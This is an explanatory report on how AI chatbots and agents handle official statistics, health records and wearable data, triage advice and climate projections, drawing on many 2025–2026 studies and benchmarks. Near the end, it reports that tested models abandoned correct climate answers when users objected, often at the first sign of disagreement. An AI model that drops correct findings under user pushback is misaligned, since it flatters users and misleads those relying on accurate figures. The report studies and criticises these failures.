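When a chatbot answers from memory or a web search, there may be no database query to go wrong, and the figure itself may be made up. The best-known test of this comes from the IMF's statistics department. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025. The prompt named the source, the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The blog Conversable Economist quotes the procedure and the results:

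- Ten requests in the same conversation gave 34% correct answers.
- Ten requests in ten separate conversations gave 17%.
- Five requests in one conversation, with a copy of the publication loaded, gave 14%.

These percentages are presumably shares of individual figures, of which a complete table has 56, because no number of correct tables out of five comes to 14%. Supplying the publication clearly didn't help, but with only five attempts the difference between 17% and 14% is too small to show that it did harm.

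Published accounts of the test name only ChatGPT, not the model behind it, which must be fairly old by now. Kroese (2025), the IMF's chief statistician, described the same kind of failure in *Instilling Trust through Statistics* in December 2025, three months before the paper came out. Kroese wrote that most of the numbers were close but incorrect, and argued that this may be more dangerous than being wildly wrong because people are less likely to notice. Most readers would be suspicious of a 12% growth rate for Germany, but hardly anyone would question one that was off by a few tenths of a point.

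Nobody seems to have repeated the test with models from late 2026, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products. The closest thing to a repeat, *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (Market Research Society, 2025), is also old. In it, two data scientists asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the United Kingdom's quarterly growth in 1973. Gemini matched all four official figures. Microsoft Copilot got all four wrong at the first attempt and all four right at the second. ChatGPT was off by 0.1 points in two quarters and refused to answer when asked again. Perplexity gave a different answer every time.

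Some of the near misses may once have been official figures. The same testers found two pages on the British statistical office's website with different figures for early 1973, apparently because the office had revised them. Statistical offices revise growth figures for years after first publishing them, so a model that draws on an older edition will give a figure that is close but incorrect. A statistician would check which edition a figure came from, but a chatbot's user may not know that more than one exists.

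Accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested leading models on questions from Nigerian official statistics and found that they were less accurate in languages with less text on the web. People who speak those languages may also have fewer other ways to get the figure.

### The Eurostat benchmark

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested a model that did query the official source. In early September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on 30 tasks using seven datasets from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Some tasks involved finding a single value, such as a population, but more than half required a calculation or a ranking, such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment. For each task, the model wrote a short program that fetched data from Eurostat's live service and printed an answer.

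Necula ran every task three times under each of four conditions, which makes 360 runs:

- In the first condition, the model received the task, the name of the dataset and the format for the answer.
- In the second, it also received a metadata card that explained the dataset's codes and units.
- In the third, it had the card and up to three attempts. If a program failed visibly, the model saw an error message before it tried again.
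- In the fourth, it had the card and the same three attempts, but after a failure it simply received the original request again, with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

An answer counted as exact only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, form, values and unit were all correct. If the program ran and printed a valid output but got any of these wrong, the answer counted as a silent error.

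| Condition | Programs that ran | Exact answers | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 71 of 90 | 25 of 90 (27.8%) | 46 of 71 (64.8%) |
| Metadata | 69 of 90 | 46 of 90 (51.1%) | 23 of 69 (33.3%) |
| Metadata, three attempts, error messages | 90 of 90 | 69 of 90 (76.7%) | 21 of 90 (23.3%) |
| Metadata, three attempts, no messages | 87 of 90 | 69 of 90 (76.7%) | 18 of 87 (20.7%) |

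The first two conditions show most clearly that a program can run successfully and still give a wrong answer. The metadata card made no real difference to how often the programs ran, but it nearly doubled the number of exact answers. Most of the gain came from filters, where the number of runs that went wrong fell from 39 to 4. On tasks that depended on picking the right statistical concept, the model got none of 12 runs right without the card and 5 with it.

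Other work supports the finding about metadata. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, gave three models 100 questions about a retailer's database, with and without a short document that explained its terms. Such a document might define inventory as the latest daily count rather than a sum over time. The document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points, from about half to about two thirds, and the three models did equally well. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells software for writing such definitions, so they had an interest in the result. But they also cite an older benchmark in which a sentence of explanation raised GPT-4's accuracy from 35% to 55% and human experts' accuracy from 72% to 93%. People evidently need the metadata too, and part of a specialist's advantage is that she already knows what it contains.

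The extra attempts helped less than the table appears to show. All three conditions with metadata started from the same prompt, but the first attempts produced 46 exact answers in one, 55 in another and 59 in the third, presumably by chance. Retries with error messages added 14 exact answers and retries without them added 10, gains of 16 and 11 percentage points. The gain in the table appears to be nearly 26. Some failures were also artificial. In the condition with metadata and a single attempt, a safety filter rejected 15 programs for loading a forbidden module.

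The retries also could not directly correct a silent error, such as an answer in the wrong unit, because the model got another attempt only if its program failed the safety check, crashed or printed something in the wrong format. The error messages did not improve accuracy either, since the model did just as well when it received the original request again.

In the two best conditions, about one in five of the programs that ran was still silently wrong. Not all of these errors would mislead a reader. Of the 21 in the condition with error messages, nine gave the answer in the wrong form, such as a list instead of a single number, which a reader might not mind. The other 12 had a wrong unit, value or filter. Necula never accepted percent in place of percentage points, so "5%" for a 5-point gap counted as an error.

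Strict scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. In an earlier run of the same tasks, the instructions left out two format details that the scoring program required, and the condition with error messages scored 53.3% instead of 76.7%. The Dutch benchmark has the same problem. No model scored above 16% on its strictest measures, but 17% to 53% of answers, depending on the run, had exactly the right data and values and failed only because of their layout, typically a missing label column.

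The 76.7% score could understate or overstate how well the model would answer a member of the public's questions about European statistics. Necula ran the model with thinking disabled, so it couldn't work through the problem before writing the program, which probably lowered its score. But every task named the dataset to use, so the model didn't have to find it, a step that causes many failures elsewhere. Most users don't know what the dataset is called, and their questions are vaguer than a benchmark's. The test also covered only one model and 30 tasks, with no human comparison group. Someone using Eurostat's website without help would have to choose from the same datasets and units, and nobody knows how many of the tasks they would get right.

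### What a live source fixes

Necula's programs took their data directly from Eurostat, and a check on all 30 tasks confirmed that the live figures matched the stored answers. The silent errors therefore came from choosing the wrong data or mishandling it, not from invented or outdated numbers.

The IMF addresses invented figures with StatGPT, in which the model writes a query to an official database and never supplies the number itself. According to Tebrake and colleagues, it retrieves the exact published figure every time. This removes the failure they found in ChatGPT, where the figure in the table often differed from the one the IMF had published. But as with any live source, the model still has to choose which figure to fetch. Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* warns that where the metadata is poor, even a well-designed system can return the wrong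 series, unit or period. For instance, it may treat "inflation" as whichever measure is easiest to find.

Like a real court case that doesn't support the argument, a real figure that answers the wrong question is harder to catch than an invented one. A reader told that one in five of the town's young people is unemployed can follow the link, find 20% in the official table and reasonably conclude that the answer is right. To discover the mistake, she would have to notice "percentage of the labour force" in the column heading and know that the labour force excludes 600 of the town's 1,000 young people.

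## Errors in reading health records and sensor data

A model can misread what a patient's records mean for that patient even when it receives them complete and correct. A column in a statistical table has a definition, but the meaning of a resting heart rate or a blood result also depends on the device, the person's earlier values and the reason for the measurement. Little of this appears beside the number.

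### A heart graded from F to B

The best-known example is a single anecdote from Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post. In January 2026 he gave ChatGPT Health access to ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. When he asked for recommendations and red flags, ChatGPT advised him to talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate and praised his sleep and activity. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* carries his full account.

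When Fowler questioned the grade, ChatGPT replied that it was a blunt readout based only on the device's data and that his medical records would allow a more useful score. He connected them, and the grade rose to a D. His doctor disagreed with the F and considered Fowler's risk of a heart attack so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who has long promoted AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless".

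Fowler then asked the same question repeatedly, and the grade varied between F and B. ChatGPT lost track of his age, his sex and some of his recent vital signs between conversations. Anthropic's Claude, which gained a similar connection to Apple Health a few days after ChatGPT Health appeared, gave him a C. Its grade varied between C and B-minus when he repeated the question.

Both chatbots relied on VO2 max, the maximum oxygen the body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly takes a treadmill and a mask, and the watch only estimates it. Apple says it has validated its fitness measures, but independent researchers have found that the estimates can be too low, by 13% on average. For a man with a true value of 40, that error would give a reading of about 35. ChatGPT based much of its negative assessment on this number, and Claude graded it D-plus, as though it were a laboratory result.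 ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, which Topol thinks is too imprecise to be the main basis for a judgement.

The resting heart rate data had a different problem. When Fowler had ChatGPT plot the data, he saw big swings each time he had bought a new watch. Statisticians call this a break in the series, and a statistical office would normally mark it with a footnote. The "notable increase" in ChatGPT's first answer may partly have come from a change of watch rather than a change in his heart.

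Some of ChatGPT's answers also left out better evidence, the recent blood tests in Fowler's records. Doctors usually estimate the risk of heart disease from facts such as age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, none of which requires a watch. His doctor then ordered another blood test, which neither chatbot had suggested, that included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* questions whether he needed the test, since the doctor had just described his risk as very low.

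Medicine has no agreed scale for turning a decade of watch data into a letter grade, so the models could not have justified one even if they had read the data perfectly. Fowler got a grade partly because he asked for one, but a doctor can turn down such a request and explain which question the data could answer. ChatGPT was also able to decline, since it refused to estimate the age at which he would die. It was more useful for narrower requests, such as plotting his data or comparing his activity before and after he had children.

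OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently in each conversation, and that it was working on stability before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots vary by nature and Claude can give only general context for health data. Both companies said their products were not meant for clinical assessment. These statements don't explain why the models treated a rough estimate as a measurement.

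MedCity News includes another anecdote alongside Fowler's. Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare, has a 27-year-old daughter with a rare autoimmune disease. A clinical trial had turned the daughter down because her records listed ulcerative colitis. She uploaded the records to ChatGPT Health, which suggested that she had a milder form of colitis that wouldn't exclude her. It also found a note on an old tonsil biopsy that recommended checking for autoimmune disease, which Gleason says everyone had missed. The article doesn't report whether a doctor agreed about the colitis or whether the trial accepted her. Still, language models are much better suited to finding a sentence in thousands of pages than to grading heart health, and the patient can show the sentence to a doctor.

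### How much answers vary

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, measured how much ChatGPT's answers to ordinary health questions vary. They took 50 questions that patients had posted on an online consultation site and submitted each one three times, always in a new conversation. They did this with two versions of the model, through ChatGPT and through the programming interface that researchers normally use. They also tested ChatGPT Health, which activated for 42 of the questions.

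For each pair of answers, they listed the clinical concepts, such as diagnoses, tests and referrals, that the answers added to the question. They then divided the number of concepts that appeared in both answers by the number that appeared in at least one. The overlap was about 65% for GPT-5.3, the default model at the time, and 62% for GPT-5.4. An answer from GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT added nearly seven concepts on average, so two answers to the same question typically shared about five, and each had one or two that the other lacked.

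The sources varied much more. Two GPT-5.4 answers to the same question shared only 17–18% of the web pages they cited, or about one of the four or five pages cited in each answer.

Answers can vary without being wrong. Two doctors would also mention different things, and a patient may lose nothing if an answer omits one of several reasonable suggestions. But a patient who asks once can't tell whether the omitted item was the test she needed. Pu and colleagues didn't connect any medical records or watch data, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Fowler's. A model with years of personal data to draw on has more ways to arrive at a different answer.

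### Sensor data from more than one person

*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, tests models on real records from 200 people. The records contain up to 500 days of 16 daily measures, such as steps, sleep and resting heart rate, and the results of 17 blood tests. Fourteen models were given 4,084 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options, so guessing would score 10%. The best model scored 72.9% and the worst 19.6%, and most scored below 60%.

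Some questions required a calculation, such as finding which two measures rose and fell together most closely, and others required a medical interpretation. The models generally had trouble working out answers from the raw measurements, and the stronger ones did clearly worse when a question combined two or more measures. Grading someone's heart health over ten years requires a model to work from raw measurements and to combine different measures.

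Fowler's question was also harder than anything in the benchmark. Lee and colleagues wanted questions with one defensible answer, so they excluded people with ambiguous data and patterns that disappeared when they removed a single day. Real users don't filter their questions this way. A multiple-choice test also can't show whether a model can detect when the data support no answer, because one of the ten options is always right.

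If the data show what happened but not why, models tend to supply a reason. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues had three models use data from phones and other devices to explain unusual days for American college students, such as days with poor sleep or low activity. In many of the 14,922 explanations, the model described the unusual day correctly and then blamed stress, fatigue or social withdrawal, which the data couldn't establish. A student may remember whether he was stressed that week, but he can't easily check whether stress kept him awake.

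Zhu and colleagues checked each explanation for 16 kinds of overreach and found an average of slightly more than two per explanation when the model had no special instructions. Adding more data reduced the problem in two of the three datasets but made no difference in the third, which included information about the students' classes. That information made it easy to tell a story about workload without showing that workload was the cause. All three models were small, so leading chatbots may well do better, but Fowler's case suggests that extra records don't automatically make an interpretation sounder.

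### Why healthy people get abnormal results

Blood tests come with more guidance than watch data, because the laboratory usually prints a reference range beside each value and flags anything outside it. The range typically covers the middle 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person has a 5% chance of a flag on any one test.

With several tests, these chances add up quickly. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of a flag on another, a healthy person avoids a flag on all *n* of them with probability 0.95ⁿ. So:

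chance of at least one flag = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 tests, this is 1 − 0.36, or 64%.

| Number of independent tests | Chance that a healthy person gets at least one flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 40 | 87% |

A healthy person who has 20 tests gets one flag on average and has a 26% chance of getting two or more. A chatbot that looks for a medical explanation for every flag will therefore wrongly report problems in many healthy people.

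Real tests are rarely independent. Judith Miller's two puzzling results, a high carbon dioxide level and a low anion gap, are an example. The carbon dioxide figure on a routine blood panel mostly reflects bicarbonate, and laboratories calculate the anion gap by subtracting bicarbonate and chloride from sodium. A high carbon dioxide result therefore lowers the anion gap, so both of her flags may mostly reflect the same bicarbonate reading. Because linked tests tend to be flagged together, the chance of at least one flag in 20 tests falls below 64%, but the average is still one flag per healthy person.

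A value inside the range can also be a warning. If a laboratory's range for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is 0.6 to 1.2, a patient whose level goes from 0.7 to 1.1 gets no flag either time. But her level has risen by more than half, and her kidneys may be failing to clear it. For cholesterol, many laboratories print a treatment target instead of a range for healthy people, because a common level can still be unhealthy.

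A screenshot of one result usually does not show the earlier values needed to spot a rise like the one in creatinine. Connected records should help, and OpenAI lists comparing new results with earlier ones as one of their main uses. But connected records also contain more tests, and therefore more abnormal flags with no clinical significance.

### Plain-language radiology reports

Radiologists write their reports for the doctor who ordered the scan, in language that most patients can't follow. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies in which a model rewrote such reports for patients. Patients and other lay readers rated the originals an average of 2.16 for understandability on a five-point scale, and the rewritten versions 4.04. The reading level dropped from that of a university student to that of an 11- to 13-year-old.

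Clinicians gave the rewritten reports 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy, but their average scores were lower for suitability for release (3.93) and for agreement that the text could do no harm (3.79). The lay ratings measure how well readers felt they understood a report, so they can be high even when the report contains errors.

About 7.2% of the rewritten reports contained an error, such as a missing or invented finding, and 0.9% contained a clinically significant error, meaning one that could change the apparent diagnosis or its severity. The 0.9% estimate comes from only two studies, which found 38 such reports among 4,037, and its confidence interval is 0.6% to 1.5%.

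The risk is low for one patient with one scan, but a hospital that sent out 1,000 rewritten reports a day would send about nine with a clinically significant error, or nearly 3,300 a year. Among a million reports, about 9,000 would contain such an error and still read as smoothly as the rest. Given the confidence interval, the number could be anywhere from 6,000 to 15,000.

Without the rewritten version, patients would have had only the original report, which they could barely follow. They misread originals too, possibly more often than 1 time in 100, but the meta-analysis has no figure for that. The rewritten report also repeats any mistake the radiologist made, because the model works from the text, not the scan.

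The error rates may be out of date, because most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Clinicians rated GPT-4 higher than GPT-3.5 for accuracy, at 4.77 against 4.09. However, researchers chose the prompts and supplied the reports, and none of the studies looked at patients who gave a chatbot their own reports, perhaps with a page missing or a leading question.

### ChatGPT Health's triage advice

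Misreading a result does the most damage when a patient has to decide how soon to get help, a decision that doctors call triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product's triage advice two days after its launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. Each of the 60 texts had 16 variants, which produced 960 responses in all. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, in whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and in whether the text included a remark such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious.

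ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency each time. Three doctors had already settled the right level from clinical guidelines. For half of the texts they accepted two neighbouring levels, and for the other half only one. The results for the second half were:

| Right advice | Texts | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and monitor | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
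| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The bottom row, which made headlines, shows that ChatGPT Health told patients to wait a day or two in 33 of 64 emergency responses, or 52%. This rate is a poor estimate for emergencies in general. The four emergency texts covered only two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such error. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that the bot got textbook emergencies right and had trouble when the answer depended on how long a patient could wait.

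All five errors on ketoacidosis occurred when the text included laboratory values. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms, but in 11 of the 16 that also gave the values. It recognised the condition from the numbers but called the case mild, and one answer described the potassium and creatinine levels as reassuring. Ketoacidosis is an emergency even when the first numbers look mild, because it can worsen quickly.

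Elsewhere, adding findings reduced the share of responses that gave overly urgent advice to patients who could safely have stayed at home from 95% to 34%. Normal results seem to have made the model's advice less urgent, which was right for a sore throat with a negative strep test. In another scenario, a patient described suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal blood results, although blood tests don't measure suicide risk.

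An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT to discuss health. The instructions required a single letter from A to D, even if the model would normally have asked a question first. Real conversations do seem to differ. In August, Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health asked for more information in 91% of its answers, though probably few of the questions in their study were about emergencies.

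Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested the objection on five other models. They gave each model an asthma case 25 times in the letter format and 25 times with the model answering in its own words. With letters, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, but all three recommended it every time when answering in their own words. Two Claude models correctly recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

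The format clearly matters, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia. Across all 17 scenarios, replacing the exam format with messages like those a patient might write raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. Two of the five models also judged the free-text answers to those messages. When the researchers used the original study's exact wording for asthma and ketoacidosis, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 32 variants, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16.

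Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than clinicians do. Lin describes a trial that supports this in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Chatbots identified far fewer conditions when lay people described a scenario than when researchers entered the full text.

Other tests of triage have had better results. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% and generally recognised the cases that needed immediate care. However, half of the test cases were emergencies, so a model that always sent people to hospital would have scored 50%. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line.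 Many patients in Britain would otherwise use that checker. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to hospital. The symptom checker sent four and referred the fifth, a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure, to a nurse by phone. With only five emergencies, that difference could easily be chance.

The model that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, a small version of GPT-5, is also several generations old. OpenAI reported in July that newer models were better at recognising when somebody needs urgent care, but it relied on its own evaluations. Running the asthma and ketoacidosis cases on the current version would be a useful independent check, provided the model could ask questions and answer in its own words.

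## How uncertainty in the data is lost, and how non-experts read it

A watch's estimate of VO2 max can be checked with a treadmill test, but no test can show how warm a town will be in 2050, so climate scientists give a range. The range is as much a part of the result as the number in the middle. A chat interface that reports only the middle number leaves out most of the finding, even if the number comes from the right source.

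### Why a town has no single temperature for 2050

Suppose a council officer asks a chat interface how hot her town will be in 2050. A climate adviser would see three obstacles to a single answer. They are the ones that the US National Academies list in a passage quoted in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026):

- Future emissions are unknown. Climate scientists deal with this by using scenarios, each of which describes one possible path for emissions. A scenario is a "what if", and it usually comes without a probability.
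- Climate models differ in structure. They divide the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and have to approximate anything smaller than a box, such as a cloud. Research teams do this in different ways, so their models warm by different amounts under the same emissions. The differences between the results are called the model spread.
- The climate varies naturally. Some summers are hotter than others even when emissions don't change.

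The following hypothetical figures show how much warmer the town's average summer would be in 2041–2060 than it is today:

| | Lower emissions | Higher emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.8 °C | +1.3 °C |
| Model B | +1.2 °C | +1.8 °C |
| Model C | +1.7 °C | +2.5 °C |

Moving from lower to higher emissions adds between 0.5 and 0.8 °C, while switching from model A to model C adds 0.9 or 1.2 °C. So in this example, the choice of model matters more at mid-century than the choice of scenario. By 2100 the scenario usually matters more, because emissions have had longer to diverge.

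All six figures are averages over 20 years, and a single summer can be well above or below the average. If the town's summers vary with a standard deviation of 1 °C, about 95% of them fall within 2 °C of the average. Under model B with lower emissions, the summer of 2050 would probably be between 0.8 °C cooler and 3.2 °C warmer than an average summer now. It has about a 12% chance of being cooler than an average summer now, even though the town has warmed.

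The mean of the six figures, 1.55 °C, looks precise even though it combines outcomes that depend on emissions choices people haven't made yet. An adviser would ask what the officer needs the figure for. To choose street trees, she needs the long-term average, but to plan cooling for a care home she needs figures for the hottest days, which this table doesn't cover.

An answer based on one climate model is risky because that model may be an outlier. According to *GCMagicc v1* (2026), individual models sometimes project warming outside the 5–95% range assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Averaging many models doesn't fully solve this. For the higher scenarios, the middle and top of the group of models used in the IPCC's last assessment are up to 1 °C warmer than the IPCC's own range, which also draws on observations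 and evidence about past climates.

Rainfall is harder to project than temperature. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes an AI agent that retrieves climate model data and does the calculations itself. For the South Asian monsoon region, it found an average rise of about 25% in late-century rainfall under very high emissions. All three models it used showed an increase, but the largest (1.04 mm a day) was nearly three times the smallest (0.38 mm). In another case the average was +39%, and the paper warns against reporting that figure without the spread. An AI system can report a range if its designers make it do so.

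Users also need to know which scenario a figure comes from. The projection for South Asia used SSP5-8.5, the successor to an older high-emissions scenario called RCP8.5. In spring 2026 a revision of the scenarios discarded the high end. *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, from Media Matters, an advocacy group that monitors conservative outlets, describes how commentators used the change to attack climate science in general. A figure from the discarded scenario can still validly answer a "what if" question, but a user who gets it without the scenario's name can't tell whether the revision affects it.

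### ClimSight and wheat near Marrakech

ClimSight is a chat tool for questions about the future climate of a particular place. Kuznetsov, Jost and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming climate services with LLMs and multi-source data integration*, describe how it works. The user enters a question and a location, and then:

1. A language model checks that the question is about climate.
2. The system looks up the elevation, soil, land use and past natural disasters of the place.
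3. Two search tools look for relevant passages, one in IPCC reports and the other in further climate literature.
4. The system retrieves temperature, rainfall and wind from stored climate model output.
5. An agent looks up thresholds that matter for the question, such as the temperatures a crop can stand.
6. Another language model combines everything into a report.

ClimSight's climate data for 2020 to 2049 come from simulations with grid boxes 9 km across, while the data for 2070 to 2100 come from a different model with 100 km boxes. The finer grid gives more local detail but no measure of how much other models would disagree. Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge that ClimSight presents its data without quantifying the uncertainty.

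In the main ClimSight example, a user asked about the risks and benefits of growing wheat near Marrakech. ClimSight answered in 41 seconds, for about 8 cents. It warned that the average August temperature would rise from 35.11 °C in the 2020s to 36.77 °C in the 2040s, far above the 15–23 °C that suits wheat. A Moroccan agronomist would have ignored the August temperatures, because farmers there sow wheat in autumn and harvest it by early summer.

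The rainfall figures should also have prompted questions. A second version of the answer, written by a stronger model, reported that February rainfall would drop from 8.4 mm in the 2020s to 2.66 mm in the 2030s and 0.16 mm in the 2040s, and called this a decline. In such a dry place, one or two wet Februaries can dominate a ten-year average, so much of the drop may be natural variability. Running the simulation several times from slightly different starting points would help show how much. The 2020s figures are also suspiciously low. If no month gets more than 8.4 mm, the year's total is at most about 100 mm, roughly half of Marrakech's historical rainfall. Someone who knew the area would have checked the simulation against rain gauges, or at least checked the units.

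Kuznetsov and colleagues had a language model, rather than outside specialists, score ClimSight's answers to 30 questions from 1 to 5. The model compared them with reference answers that ClimSight had produced using another model and the team had checked. ClimSight with GPT-4o averaged 3.8, compared with 3.0 for GPT-4o alone. The criteria were completeness, accuracy, relevance, and clarity and coherence, so an answer could get full marks without mentioning uncertainty.

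Kuznetsov and colleagues rightly criticise GPT-4o used on its own for giving broad ranges, such as a rise of 1–5 °C, that are of little use to a planner. But a temperature of 36.77 °C is more useful only if it is about right, and the user has no way to tell whether it is.

### The UKCP18 assistant

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, published the UK Climate Projections (UKCP18) in 2018. More than 11,000 people are registered to use the data, and they can already put questions to a specialist through a helpdesk. Biswas, Chahout and colleagues built a prototype chatbot to take over typical helpdesk questions because there are too few experts to meet demand (*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation to Communicate UK Climate Change Information*, 2025).

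The chatbot searches 85 documents, including scientific reports, fact sheets and guidance. In the version that most testers preferred, a language model first rewrites the question in three ways, since a search can miss a passage that uses different words. The system then picks the documents whose summaries fit best, finds the most relevant paragraphs in them and expands each paragraph to the whole section around it. GPT-3.5 is instructed to write an answer using only this text. Retrieving whole sections should help preserve caveats, which often appear a few paragraphs away from the finding they limit.

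Ten Met Office experts rated the answers to four real helpdesk questions. On average they agreed that the answers were relevant, understandable, specific, comprehensive and authoritative, though they rated comprehensiveness lowest. They then used the chatbot for a realistic task. The seven who used the preferred version rated it positively on every criterion, but the three who used another version had trouble getting the information they needed.

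One expert complained that the chatbot worked from "just a headline message" and not the underlying data, which made its answers vague. The UKCP18 chatbot has documents that discuss ranges but can't look up the figures for the officer's town, whereas ClimSight has local figures without a range. An automated check by Biswas and colleagues found that, on average, the preferred version's answers contained about a third of the names, keywords and numbers in the text it had retrieved. Any summary leaves things out, and the check didn't separate caveats from other details, so it can't show how many caveats were lost.

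The ratings are encouraging, but they come from a small panel at the organisation that produces the projections and helped to build the chatbot. No council officers, farmers or other typical users took part. Experts can also fill in a missing caveat from memory without noticing that it is missing.

### How leading models do on climate questions

Most people who ask about the climate use a general chatbot instead of a specialised tool. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of leading models with "hybrid" answers, which people wrote with the help of a weaker model. Most of these writers were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in climate fields. The questions came from users of a climate chatbot, and senior climate scientists approved the marking guides.

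An automated judge ranked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 well above the hybrid answers. But the researchers who rated the answers by hand put only Claude Opus 4.1 clearly above the hybrid answers, and ranked GPT-5 last of the five sets they compared. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the raters had grown used to the style of Google's Gemini, which had helped to write the hybrid answers. When the senior scientists rejudged 72 of the disputed comparisons, they tended to agree with the automated judge, though the margins of error were wide. Even on the less favourable ratings, a general chatbot from 2025 could roughly match a young researcher with an AI assistant, which is far more expert help than most people have.

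The models' answers were weakest on evidence. Between 10% and 25% of their references didn't exist, though the models had no web search, and having it would probably have helped. The senior scientists also had to correct the marking guides a model had drafted. Some of the drafts lacked scientific nuance or were overconfident. Huebscher and colleagues link this to published research, which over-represents positive findings.

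Newer results show a similar gap between knowing facts and weighing evidence. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models for a report presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models got 88–96% of textbook questions right, but only 71–77% when asked whether evidence supported or contradicted a claim. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

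Scores on textbook questions are weak evidence of how well chatbots answer the questions people really ask. In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) compared thousands of questions people had put to chatbots with a widely used set of test questions. About 60% of the test questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among the real ones. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they asked much more about policy and energy.

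Models are also weak on questions about a particular town. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found that models answering from memory captured average global warming but not its regional pattern. The council officer might therefore get a figure closer to the global average than to the one for her town.

The UNESCO report also tested what happens when a user objects to a correct answer. All 15 models changed their answers at least some of the time. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement. A quotation from the lead author in the article seems to misstate this as eight in ten of all answers changing. A user who dislikes the upper end of a projection may be able to get the model to drop it by objecting, which would be harder with a climate adviser.

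### What gets lost from a climate assessment

The IPCC has a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. It expresses confidence, from very low to very high, according to how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where its authors can estimate a probability, they use these terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
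| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

If the IPCC calls a change "likely" and a chatbot says it "will" happen, the user isn't told that there is up to a one-in-three chance it won't. In *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, Al Khourdajie (2025) argues that language models are prone to this error because they generate probable wording, and smooth paraphrases often leave out terms like "likely". He considers the problem inherent in current models and advises developers to copy key findings word for word. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how often models drop these terms. Since a model can also copy "very likely" and its definition into an answer, how often the terms are lost matters more than whether the flaw is inherent.

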